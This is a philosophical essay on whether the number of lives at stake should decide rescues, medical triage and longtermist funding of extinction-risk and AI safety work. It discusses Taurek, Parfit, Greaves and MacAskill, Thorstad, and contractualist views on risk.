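Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he thinks this is because the ship belongs to the citizens. They have equal claims to its use, so the captain must follow a policy that all of them could accept in advance. If none of them knows where a disaster will strike, they can all accept a policy of saving the larger number because it gives each of them the best chance of rescue. The captain can then justify leaving the few behind without telling them that their deaths are the lesser evil.

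Taurek thinks most people would accuse the captain of violating a duty to the people in the north if he went south because his friends were there, but would not accuse a private citizen who did the same with his own boat. On this view, a government that spends taxes on reducing the risk of disasters may have to count lives even if a private donor does not have to.

Hardly anyone votes on where rescue ships should go, and Taurek concedes that citizens have agreed to the policy only "theoretically, anyway". But even if they never agreed to it, their uncertainty can be real, and when it is, the policy improves each citizen's chance of rescue.

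People often know in advance whether they will be in the larger or the smaller group. Taurek imagines an island where most people live in the north, a few live in the south, and everyone must decide whether to invest equally in a rescue ship. The southerners can see that a policy of saving the larger number will give them less for their money. They might still pay if that is the best they can do, but with enough bargaining power they might hold out for an equal chance of rescue, lower premiums or some benefit elsewhere. Taurek has no patience with northerners who tell them that morality requires them to accept the policy, and he thinks it would be less hypocritical simply to force them.

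In a footnote, he considers the reply that the ship is one of many public projects and that the southerners may gain from others, but he despairs of finding a clear argument in this "mare's nest". The reply deserves more attention, because someone who is sure to lose under one policy may be much less sure of losing under a whole government budget. Whether the gains and losses even out is a factual question, and for some minorities they may not.

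Taurek also asks what the islanders should do if they use their ship to help a poorer island nearby. Most of them would send it first to the port with more people, and he doubts that this shows equal concern for the few who live elsewhere. Charities are in much the same position, because the people they help did not pay for the resources and have no claim to them. A charity could still ask what rule those people would have wanted before they knew who would need help. But if they have always known, the charity has no reason on that basis to favor the larger group.

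### Organs and ventilators

Some real rules for scarce medical resources do not simply maximize the number of survivors. A patient who needs two organs is in David's position, since the same organs could save two other people. According to Moreno, the 2020 policies of the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network in effect gave such patients a better chance than patients who needed one organ. The 2019 policies of Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, gave both kinds of patient an equivalent chance. She compares a waiting list to a natural lottery, because chance largely determines when someone falls ill and joins it.

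These rules fit equal chances better than a duty to save the most people, but they are weak evidence that the people who wrote them rejected counting lives. A transplant service might adopt the same rules because they are simple, or because the public trusts them enough to keep donating organs.

Moreno's other example is a German law on triage, the allocation of intensive care when there is not enough for everyone. She writes that if two patients each needed the last ventilator for a week and a third needed it for two weeks, the law would not give priority to the two. Parliament added this law to the Protection Against Infection Act as section 5c in December 2022, for shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could consider only each patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and had to ignore disability,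 age and frailty. They also could not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

The law combined different principles and was not a version of Taurek's coin toss. If one patient had an 80% chance of surviving with a ventilator and another had a 30% chance, the law gave priority to the first, which tends to save more lives. But if the second patient was already using the ventilator, he kept it. Assuming that both would die without it, letting him keep it meant that 0.5 fewer lives were saved on average.

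The Federal Constitutional Court declared the law, section 5c, void in an order of September 23, 2025, according to the official notice, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). Medical workers had complained that the law infringed their freedom to practice their occupation. The court agreed, because the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage, which is a matter for the states. The Library of Congress notes that the decision is retroactive, so the section counts as never having been in effect.

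The court did not decide whether the content of the rules was acceptable, and the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the German disability council, stresses that the judges did not find the ban on reallocating ventilators unlawful in substance. The states may now pass their own rules. Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift 99. GMK*, the public record of the state health ministers' 2026 conference, lists a uniform approach to triage on the agenda. In a reply published by the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, the Berlin government said the states were discussing whether and how to act together.

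People with disabilities are in a similar position to Taurek's southerners. A healthy person who doesn't know whether the next pandemic will put her in intensive care might agree to whatever rule saves the most lives, but someone with a severe disability may already expect such a rule to put him last. In 2021, a complaint by people with severe disabilities led the court to order the legislature to protect them, and that duty still stands. But it is a duty not to discriminate, and someone who accepts it can still think that doctors should save two patients instead of one when all three have the same prospects.

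### People who have not been born

Moreno thinks that skeptics can accept rules agreed in advance, but that no such agreement could cover all future generations. One of her reasons is that people alive today know when they live. Nearly everyone who will ever live may live later, so a rule that favored the larger number would put today's people last. They have always known this, so the rule was never in their interest, and they are even more certain to lose than the southerners.

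This objection seems right if people consider only their own prospects. Many people also care about their grandchildren and might agree to a rule that helps later generations, but then their concern for those generations justifies the rule, and the agreement adds little. The objection also does not rule out agreements among people now alive. A healthy adult does not know whether she will die of a heart attack, in a pandemic or in an AI catastrophe, so she could agree to spend money where it would prevent the most deaths among her contemporaries. Patients who already need an operation would have had to agree before they fell ill.

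Moreno's other reason concerns people who do not yet exist. For the argument to include them, each would have to be about equally likely to be born at any time in the future. She doubts that this makes sense, and any uncertainty about when a person would be born would vanish as soon as that person came into existence.

Her doubt about the lottery over birth dates does not show that unborn people have no prospects. A building code passed today can improve the chances of people born in 2050, whoever they turn out to be. But the argument from prior agreement works only if people might, for all they know, belong to either group, and someone born in 2050 never had a chance of being born in 1980.

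A longtermist could reply that the agreement can be imaginary. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are or which generation they belong to. Moreno answers that this assumes a view of impartiality that skeptics reject. They think being impartial means giving an equal chance to the people who are actually in danger, even if those people would have chosen differently had they known less.

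Her answer is consistent, but if imaginary agreements have no force, skeptics cannot use one to explain why a stranger who comes across the six patients should save the five, or why the southerners should accept the captain's policy. In those cases, a strict skeptic can only recommend tossing a coin.

### When the money can be divided

A lottery is useful when one side must get everything. Moreno gives the example of a career, since choosing one kind of work often rules out others. Money can be divided, so if two poor people need help and one needs more, she would split it according to need instead of drawing lots for all of it. For a good that can't be shared, she would consider how far apart the claims are. Someone with two broken arms might get a better chance in a lottery than someone with one, but someone facing death should perhaps take priority over someone with a broken arm without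 any lottery.

Splitting a resource makes sense only if its benefit can be divided too. The owner could divide the drug into six equal doses, but that would save nobody, because each of the five needs a fifth of it and David needs all of it. Funding half a clinical trial could be just as useless.

Many research and aid budgets, including the OpenAI Foundation's, can usefully be divided between programs. Dividing the money gives the people each program might help some chance of benefiting, which partly answers the complaint that David could make.

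Dividing the money may save at least as many lives as giving it all to one program. Suppose the first $10 million spent on either of two programs would save 100 people and the next $10 million spent on that program would save 40. A funder with $20 million would save 140 people by backing one program and 200 by splitting the money equally, so someone who only wants to save as many people as possible would also divide it.

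The disagreement returns when each extra dollar does as much good as the first. Suppose one program saves 100 people for every $10 million it receives, and another saves 20. Spending all $20 million on the first program would save 200 people, and splitting it evenly would save 120. A skeptic can defend the split by saying that the 20 people the second program would save have claims as strong as anyone else's. A funder who, like Broome, weighs fairness against lives must decide whether the fairness of the split is worth 80 more deaths.

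Equal concern does not settle how large each share should be. An even split between the programs treats the two groups alike, as the coin does, while a split in proportion to the number of people at risk treats individuals alike, as the weighted lottery does. If ten patients are on one side and a hundred million people on the other, a proportional split of a $1 billion budget would give the patients about $100 in total, too little for even one operation. The number of people is also a poor guide to how much money a group needs, because the same safety research could protect all hundred million at once, while each patient needs a separate operation.

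Moreno would base the division on the strength of each person's claim, but she admits that this is very hard when the people affected are spread across all of time. Deciding which claims deserve consideration, and perhaps holding a weighted lottery among them, would be at least as hard as working out which policy has the best consequences.

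## The argument from vast numbers of future lives

People now alive can agree on a rule with each other, but not with people who may never be born. Anyone who wants those possible people to affect today's budgets therefore needs a basis other than agreement, and longtermists usually appeal to how many of them there could be.

### From two wars to a million lives

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit expects most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the first war, in which billions die. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Survivors of the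 first war could rebuild, so nearly all of human history might still lie ahead of them. The second war would kill only another 1% of the population, but it would also prevent that future.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on this argument in 2013, and Thorstad (2023) sets out the calculation in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth a hundred million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and conscious software.

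Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper they first released in 2019, started from a smaller number. They gave humanity a 1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, with ten billion people in each century. A billion years is 10⁷ centuries, so the expected number of future people is at least

0.01 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁵

or one quadrillion. If a project lowers the probability of extinction by only one in a billion, then

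10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁶

and the project counts as saving a million lives.

However, the project prevents only eight expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Nearly all of the million "lives" belong to people who would otherwise never exist, so an operation that saves ten patients would prevent more deaths than the project does.

In a revised version of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply the method to AI. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. This spending would lower the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, so each $100 would lower it by one in a trillion. Spending $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives on their most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, or a trillion lives on their main estimate of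 10²⁴. By comparison, $100 spent on malaria bed nets, their benchmark for helping people now, saves about 0.025 lives.

They admit no hard data support the AI figures and say their argument depends on how little anyone was spending on such work. The first billion dollars may well do more good than the tenth, so the 2021 figures are not a reliable guide to a field that has since attracted far more money.

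### What the sum takes for granted

The argument has several premises, and a person could reject any of them while accepting the rest:

1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. People can do things now that change the probability that those future people exist.
3. A good life counts for as much in a million years as it does today.
4. A world with an additional good life in it is better than the same world without that life.
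5. The value of different people's lives adds up.
6. An uncertain benefit is worth its size multiplied by its probability.
7. When one option is better by a large enough margin, people ought to choose it.

A strict numbers skeptic such as Taurek denies that the value of different people's lives adds up. Munoz-Dardé, a milder skeptic, accepts that the number can be a reason to fund the project but denies that it creates a duty. Neither has to dispute how long humanity will last or care more about people today than about people in the distant future.

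The premise about additional good lives is a separate matter, because many people who think the number of deaths matters reject it. The best reply to David was that five deaths are bad for more people than one death is. That reply doesn't support this premise, because the question here is whether the absence of future people is bad for anyone.

A strict skeptic can accept Parfit's ranking of peace and the two wars. The first war is worse than peace for the 99% who die in it, the second is worse than the first for the remaining 1%, and neither is better for anyone. But on this view, Parfit's question of which difference is greater has no answer, because each victim loses one life in either case and the skeptic refuses to add up these losses.

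### Worse for whom, if nobody is born?

Extinction is worse for everyone it kills, but it is much harder to say that it is worse for the people who would have come later, because they would never exist. Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Greaves and MacAskill concede in the 2019 version that, in the spirit of such views, the loss of later generations is at worst neutral, and that this part of their case is fragile.

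Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, look for an answer in one of Parfit's late papers, where Parfit suggests that coming into existence can be good for a person without being *better* for them than not existing. A happy life is good for whoever lives it, even if we cannot compare it with a condition they would otherwise have been in. Beard and Kaczmarek use this to argue that future people may have claims to exist, and that critics are wrong to assume such claims must be equivalent to an existing person's claim to a benefit.

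This answers Taurek's question when the happy person comes into existence, because we can name someone for whom that is good. It helps less when humanity dies out, because nobody then has the life that would have been good, and it is unclear whose claim has gone unmet.

Many longtermists would say instead that extinction is worse even though it is worse for nobody. The best evidence that an outcome can be worse in this way comes from choices that affect who is born. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, imagines that people today can either limit climate change or spend the money on trivial benefits for themselves, which would let climate change do terrible harm to people living two thousand years from now. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be alive by then under each policy. Those who suffer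 under the selfish policy would never have been born under the other one. If their lives are still worth living, the selfish policy isn't worse for them, yet it seems clearly wrong. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

The case counts against Taurek's test. But both policies lead to a world with people in it, and one group is better off than the other. Someone can believe that it matters how well any people alive in two thousand years will live, and still see no reason to ensure that anyone is alive then.

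That distinction matters for AI because some AI catastrophes would leave the world inhabited. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses AI to make a regime permanent, and AI systems that take over and then fill other planets with beings of their own. Someone who doesn't think an empty future is a loss can still object to these futures if the beings in them would be miserable.

### Does an extra happy life make the world better?

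People who think we have reason to create happy lives often argue by comparison with miserable ones. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, and the reason seems to be how bad that life would be for the child. If a terrible life counts against creating someone, it is hard to see why a wonderful life shouldn't count in favor. Jan Narveson's well-known answer is that we should make people happy but may be neutral about making happy people. This describes the difference without explaining it. One possible explanation is that a miserable child would exist to complain about having been created, while a happy child who was never created would not exist to complain about that.

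John Broome found a problem with neutrality. Suppose Ann does not exist in one possible world, has a good life in a second, and has an even better life in a third. If adding her is neutral at both levels of wellbeing, the second and third worlds are each exactly as good as the first, so they must be as good as each other. But the third is plainly better than the second, since it is better for Ann and worse for no one.

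The puzzle has the same form as the one about Aaron, Alex and Betty, and a defender of neutrality can respond in the same way, by borrowing Muñoz's idea of parity and saying that the world without Ann is on a par with both of the others but not exactly equal to either. Broome thought such neutrality would be "greedy". If adding Ann makes a world neither better nor worse, then adding Ann and giving somebody else a headache may also make it neither better nor worse, in which case a real harm no longer counts in the comparison.

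One objection to counting every extra life is that, if each life worth living adds some value, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent decades looking for a theory that avoided it. It resembles the claim that enough headaches outweigh a death, and people who reject either one because they distrust large sums of small amounts have the same reason to reject the other.

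### Caring about survival without counting lives

A person can think extinction would be a disaster without believing any of this. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live out their natural lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early there, but Scheffler thinks many people would lose their sense that cancer research, scholarship or political reform was worth the effort. If he is right that much of what people value in their own lives depends on others coming after them, the prospect of extinction is bad for people alive today, even those who would never see it.

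Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), argues that humanity has value in itself and that the right response to this value includes wanting humanity to continue. That is a reason to have future generations, but not to have as many people in them as possible. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), uses Scanlon's contractualism to argue that people who never exist cannot object to a principle, so their absence does not make it wrong to cause extinction. On her view, causing extinction is wrong because of the suffering, early death and distress it would bring to people who do exist.

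Numbers skeptics can accept any of these views, but none of them implies that lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion counts as saving a million lives. If humanity's survival is one great good, as Frick's view suggests, then that reduction secures a billionth of that good, whether a trillion or a quadrillion people would follow us. A donor cannot tell from his view how that compares with saving ten patients' lives.

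### People who will probably exist

Floris instead gives future people a standing in the present. He calls them "expected persons", meaning persons with a sufficient probability of existing, and compares them with the dead. We can respect a dead woman's wishes because they were hers, although she no longer exists, and he thinks we can likewise take account of expected persons before they exist. On his view, people who choose the selfish climate policy wrong their distant descendants when they choose it, even if a later generation solves the problem and nobody suffers.

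Floris nevertheless gives expected persons a lower moral status than people alive today. He reasons that being likely to become a person matters only because being a person does, just as an opportunity to educate poor children matters only because educating them does. In a second version of his climate case, the money would otherwise relieve severe hunger now. He thinks the hungry should come first if the interests are equally weighty, but that a vital interest of someone in the far future can still outweigh a trivial interest of someone alive today. Floris concludes that the far future may be *a* key moral priority but not *the* key one.

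This suits a skeptic better than a longtermist, because Floris ranks rights by each holder's status and interests, not by how many people hold them. It is less clear how the view applies to extinction. Floris distinguishes expected persons from merely possible people, who could have existed but never will. If a catastrophe prevents people from existing, they were merely possible, even if they had seemed likely to exist. Floris also leaves open whether a person's status varies with the probability that the person will exist. If it does, anyone who makes extinction more likely also lowers the status of the people they endanger, which seems backwards.

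### What most people think of Parfit's comparison

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about popular opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. Their smaller catastrophe killed 80% of humanity, rather than the 99% in Parfit's example. Among British participants who ranked the outcomes as Parfit expected, with no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% saw a greater difference between 80% and everyone dying than between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

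The answers varied with the scenario. When the victims were zebras, 44% thought the step to extinction was greater. When the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, 47% did. Telling participants that humanity would otherwise have a very long future raised the figure to about half, and adding that this future would be far better than the present raised it to 77%.

Parfit was therefore right about what most people would say, and the sterilization version suggests why. With no deaths to think about, twice as many people focused on the generations that would be lost, though more than half of the people given that version still did not think the final step was the greater one. The large rise came when people were told the future would be wonderful, which fits concern for how well people will live and what they will achieve at least as well as it fits concern for how many will live.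 Because the answers depend so much on what the question brings to mind, neither side can claim that common sense supports it.

### When the stakes are high

Greaves and MacAskill argue that if the longtermist sum correctly identifies the best option, the size of the stakes can create a duty to choose that option or one close to it. They think this duty holds when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious constraint, such as a ban on torture, rules the option out. Giving to one charity instead of another meets these conditions. They point out that even people who reject utilitarianism accept something like this in wartime, when citizens may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. Stakes also affect what most people think about lying, since few agree with Kant that it is wrong to lie even to save a friend.

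Taurek would reject the starting point, because he denies that a larger number of people makes the stakes higher. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, gives a reply for those who accept it. The total at stake can be large because some people each stand to lose a great deal, or because a vast number of people each stand to lose very little. The persuasive examples are all of the first sort. For example, someone who lies to a murderer to save ten people overrides a claim not to be lied to for the sake of ten claims to life. In Heikkinen's counterexample, which works like the case of the late train, one person is left to die to prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe.

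Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also excuse at least some people who have a duty to act. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other particular person, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote or cut their carbon emissions. Heikkinen answers that small benefits can create a duty when nothing weightier competes with them. If going to vote meant leaving someone to die, the voter should stay and help. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, which a donor may have to do.

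Whether extinction is like the broken nails depends on how strong a claim to exist would be. Heikkinen thinks coming into existence is a benefit, but a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. On this view, prioritizing humanity's survival for the sake of future people is like a foundation spending $1 million to treat a million people's minor ailments over several centuries when the same money could save one person's life now.

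That comparison seems unfair to the longtermist. Eighty good years include everything a patient stands to lose and more, so if existence is a benefit at all, it is a large one. Partially aggregative theories might then allow us to add up future people's claims and weigh them against those of patients. Heikkinen's conclusion is easier to defend on the ground that people who never exist are not deprived of anything, however good their lives would have been. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, likewise argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* adds that any particular future person has only a tiny chance of existing, which further weakens each claim.

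If these theories are right, a donor must meet the strongest individual claim and is not merely permitted to prefer helping people now. Funding the option with the best results could therefore be wrong. Heikkinen advises longtermists to stop trying to accommodate such theories and argue against them instead.

### What one safe century is worth

Someone who accepts all the moral premises still has to ask whether the total is anywhere near a quadrillion. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad adopts the longtermists' moral assumptions and changes only the arithmetic. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. If a century counts only when humanity survives to the end of it, the expected value of the future is

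*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, its expected future is only four centuries long. The planet may stay habitable for a billion years, but humanity is unlikely to survive for much of that time.

Now suppose that a project removes all of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the average number that follow. So the project gains

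*r* × *v*/*r* = *v*

which is the value of one century, whatever the risk was.

| Risk in each century | Average number of centuries if humanity survives this one | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 century |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 century |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 century |

A higher risk gives the project more to prevent but leaves less of a future to protect, and the two effects cancel out.

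The million lives shrink accordingly. With ten billion people in each century and a 20% risk, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives, so lowering the risk by one in a billion saves 50. With a 1% risk it saves 1,000. For the project to save a million, the risk would have to be about one in 100,000 per century. Toby Ord, a leading advocate of reducing such risks, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. (His figure also covers disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.)

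Thorstad finds the same problem in Bostrom's scenario. With a 20% risk per century, the expected number of future lives falls from 10¹⁶ to four billion. Even tiny risks add up over such long periods. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a one-in-100,000 risk every thousand years, which would leave humanity with about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years.

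Longtermists can reply that later centuries will be worth more than this one because more people will live in them, and live better. Thorstad tests this by assuming that a century's value grows with the square of its distance from the present. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about five million times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.02% per century, but only 4.5 times as much if the risk is 20%. Growth therefore supports the argument mainly for people who think extinction is unlikely.

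A more promising reply is that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilization has the technology to destroy itself before it has learned to control it. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, lowering this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth only three, because humanity would probably not survive that long.

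Thorstad doubts anyone has shown that the risk will fall so far so soon. Going from 20% to 0.01% is a two-thousandfold drop, and hopes for wiser or more united governments are too vague to justify expecting it. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until the risk nearly disappears. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. He leaves aside whether AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single system that manages every other risk. His challenge is therefore less complete for AI than for asteroids or pandemics, because a safe transition to advanced AI might itself make later centuries safe.

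*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. This matters because an expected value includes every possibility. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century, but allows a 1% chance that humanity will be safe after this century and that 10¹⁷ people will follow. The expected number of future people is still about 10¹⁵, and the one-in-a-billion reduction in risk again counts as a million lives.

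So Thorstad has shown that nearly all of the total comes from the possibility of lasting safety, but not that the total must be small. If the probability of lasting safety is 0.001% instead of 1%, the estimate falls from a million lives to about a thousand, and nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between those figures.

### How many people there would be

These sums also assume that each century will have at least as many people as this one. Thorstad points out that most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears extended the trend and calculated that if women have 1.66 children each on average, only about twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save an expected eight lives among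 people now alive and at most 30 future lives, so the living would no longer be a negligible part of the total.

The decline in birth rates may not last for centuries, because groups that have many children might become a larger share of the population and technology might make parenthood easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and fertility treatments have not stopped the decline so far. Conscious software could multiply even if birth rates kept falling, since copying a program does not depend on anyone's wish to have children. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the Earth alone could hold 10¹⁸ future lives if digital minds are possible, ten thousand times their estimate without digital minds. But whether such minds would be conscious is still an open question.

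In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden also use population models to question whether extinction is so different from smaller disasters. In an older view that goes back to Thomas Malthus, food and land limit the population, so the survivors of a disaster multiply until the population recovers. But if people have the number of children they want regardless of how much food and land there is, the population does not recover. A war that killed half of humanity would then also halve every later generation. According to Thorstad's summary, medium-sized wars and famines in the coming decades might reduce the number of future lives by between a hundredth and a tenth as much as extinction would.

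The same reasoning can reverse Parfit's conclusion about the two wars. If the population never recovers from the first war, that war removes 99% of later generations as well as 99% of the people alive, and the second war removes only 1% more. Even someone who adds up every future life would then have to agree with most of the public that the step from peace to the first war is the greater one.

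## Whether many tiny chances outweigh a few certain deaths

Anyone who distrusts sums of future lives can count deaths instead. Someone who would save the five instead of David might then seem committed to preventing as many expected deaths as possible. If five lives outweigh one, a project that prevents fifty expected deaths should surely take priority over one that prevents ten.

But Kamm, Scanlon and Zhang all rely on the claims being equally strong, since each of the five will die without the drug, just as David will. Fifty expected deaths could mean fifty people who are certain to die, or a hundred million people who each have a one-in-two-million chance of dying. Nobody in the second group has a claim nearly as strong as David's. A person can believe that the larger group should win when the claims are equal and still deny that a hundred million very weak claims outweigh ten strong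 ones, just as most people deny that the late passengers outweigh the man on the track.

### Arthur's donation

Curran develops this thought with the choice between patients and AI research. Her donor, a philanthropist named Arthur, can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research for the benefit of a country of a hundred million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in their lifetimes. His money would halve that risk, to five in ten million. It would therefore prevent

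100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50

expected deaths, compared with ten for the treatment.

The citizens stand for people in the distant future, whose prospects we can usually change only slightly. Curran assumes for the sake of argument that future people have the same sort of claims as people alive today, so her case does not depend on whether it is bad for anyone never to be born.

She first judges the choice ex ante, by how each option changes each person's prospects. The treatment raises a patient's chance of survival from about zero to nearly one, while the research raises a citizen's by 0.0000005. If death would be equally bad for all of them, each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as each citizen's, and on Scanlon's view the citizens cannot pool their claims. Arthur must therefore treat the patients, even though funding the research would prevent five times as many expected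 deaths.

The citizens' low starting risk does not matter, because each of them would gain exactly as much if the research lowered their risk from 20% to 19.99995%. Curran allows that people in great danger may deserve some extra priority, and that a few long-term projects, such as leaving money in trust, could help future people fairly reliably. A project that cut the risk to living people by much more would also give each of them a stronger claim.

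### Vaccines, pills and lotteries

The ex ante judgment rests on the idea that the strength of a person's claim depends on their prospects. Frick (2015) defends that idea in *Contractualism and social risk* with examples about vaccines. In Heikkinen's simplified version of one example, a million children will die of a disease unless they are vaccinated, and all of them must get the same one of two vaccines. Vaccine A fails in 1% of children, and nobody can tell which. Vaccine B always works against the disease but kills children with a certain gene, and doctors know which 10,000 children have it. Either way, 10,000 children die. Most people would choose A, and the children's prospects explain why. With A, every child has a 1% risk of death, whereas with B some children face certain death and so have a powerful objection. Someone who looks only at the final losses would see no difference between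 the vaccines.

An ex post view, which looks only at final losses, can also rule out policies that improve everyone's prospects. Suppose a vaccine would protect a hundred million children from a serious but nonfatal disease, and each child has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying from the vaccine. The vaccine is a good bet for every child, but it will kill about a hundred of them. If no number of such illnesses can outweigh a death, an ex post view seems to forbid the vaccine.

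The ex ante view also has implausible implications in some cases. In an example from Curran, exactly one unidentifiable person in a group of a million will die of a disease unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. Each person would rather run a one-in-a-million risk than feel sick, so the pill is in nobody's interest beforehand, even though it would save a life. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, connects ex ante contractualism with a tension the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John thinks that judging by each person's prospects fits our intuitions in many such cases, but that it may be impossible to make it fit all of them.

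The conflict is harder to tolerate when many people will die. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a lottery that will pick eight hundred people at random from eight million New Yorkers and kill them. A rescuer can save either those eight hundred or a Californian named Ted, who is otherwise certain to die. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being picked, so the ex ante view favors Ted. In a more outlandish version, it favors saving Ted's left hand over the lives of a trillion people, as long as the lottery picks them from a large enough population.

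According to Francis, Frick responds to this problem by saying that individual claims are only one part of morality, and that we also have reasons to benefit people whoever they turn out to be. Those reasons can favor the eight hundred. Francis objects that if we add up such reasons freely, enough headaches will again outweigh a death, and if we limit them in the right way, we will no longer need the claims. The second part of this objection seems wrong, because the claims still explain the choice between the two vaccines, which benefit the same number of children. But Frick's reply also weakens the case against AI research. Heikkinen argues that the most plausible views opposed to adding up claims would favor cash for poor families over AI research, but he grants that a view like Frick's plausibly favors cash only if the research is not overwhelmingly better in expectation.

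Another response is to judge ex post. Otsuka, in *Risking Life and Limb*, argues that we should discount a harm by the chance that *someone* will suffer it, not by any particular person's chance. Eight hundred New Yorkers will certainly die in the lottery, so there are eight hundred claims as strong as Ted's, and not knowing whose they are is no reason to prefer Ted.

### When everyone lives or dies together

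If the citizens' risks were independent, Otsuka's approach could support the AI research too, because Arthur could truthfully tell the ten patients that saving them would leave about fifty other people to die. About a hundred citizens would die without the research and about fifty with it. Curran borrows Bastian Steuwer's idea of listing people by how badly they fare instead of by name. Without the research there would almost certainly be a seventy-fifth victim, and with it there almost certainly would not. That person, whoever it was, would have nearly as strong a claim as a patient.

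The AI catastrophe Curran has in mind, however, would kill everyone in the country or no one. The chance that at least 75 people die is therefore the same as the chance that at least one person dies, or at least a hundred million, and the research lowers each of these chances by 0.0000005. If Arthur treats the patients, he can be almost certain that nobody will die as a result, so he cannot justify abandoning them by pointing to people who would otherwise have died. Curran concludes that the ex post view also requires Arthur to treat the patients.

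Moreno shows the effect of linked risks with two smaller cases. In one, a thousand people are on a ship that may sink and kill them all, and you can lower the probability that it sinks by 0.001. In the other, a thousand people have a disease, and you can give each of them a medicine that lowers their own probability of dying by 0.001, independently of the others. Each person gains the same chance of survival in both cases, and each action saves one person on average. But the chance that you save anyone at all is only 0.001 on the ship. With the disease it is

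1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

because a thousand separate small chances give many opportunities for at least one success.

| People saved | Ship (linked risks) | Disease (independent risks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 36.8% |
| One | 0% | 36.8% |
| Two | 0% | 18.4% |
| Three or more | 0.1% (all 1,000) | 8.0% |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Someone who maximizes expected value has no reason to prefer either action, since a 0.001 chance of saving a thousand people is worth as much as saving one person for certain. A numbers skeptic cannot use this reasoning, because it treats saving a thousand lives as a thousand times as good as saving one. The skeptic can still want to meet at least one person's serious claim, and the medicine is over six hundred times as likely to do that.

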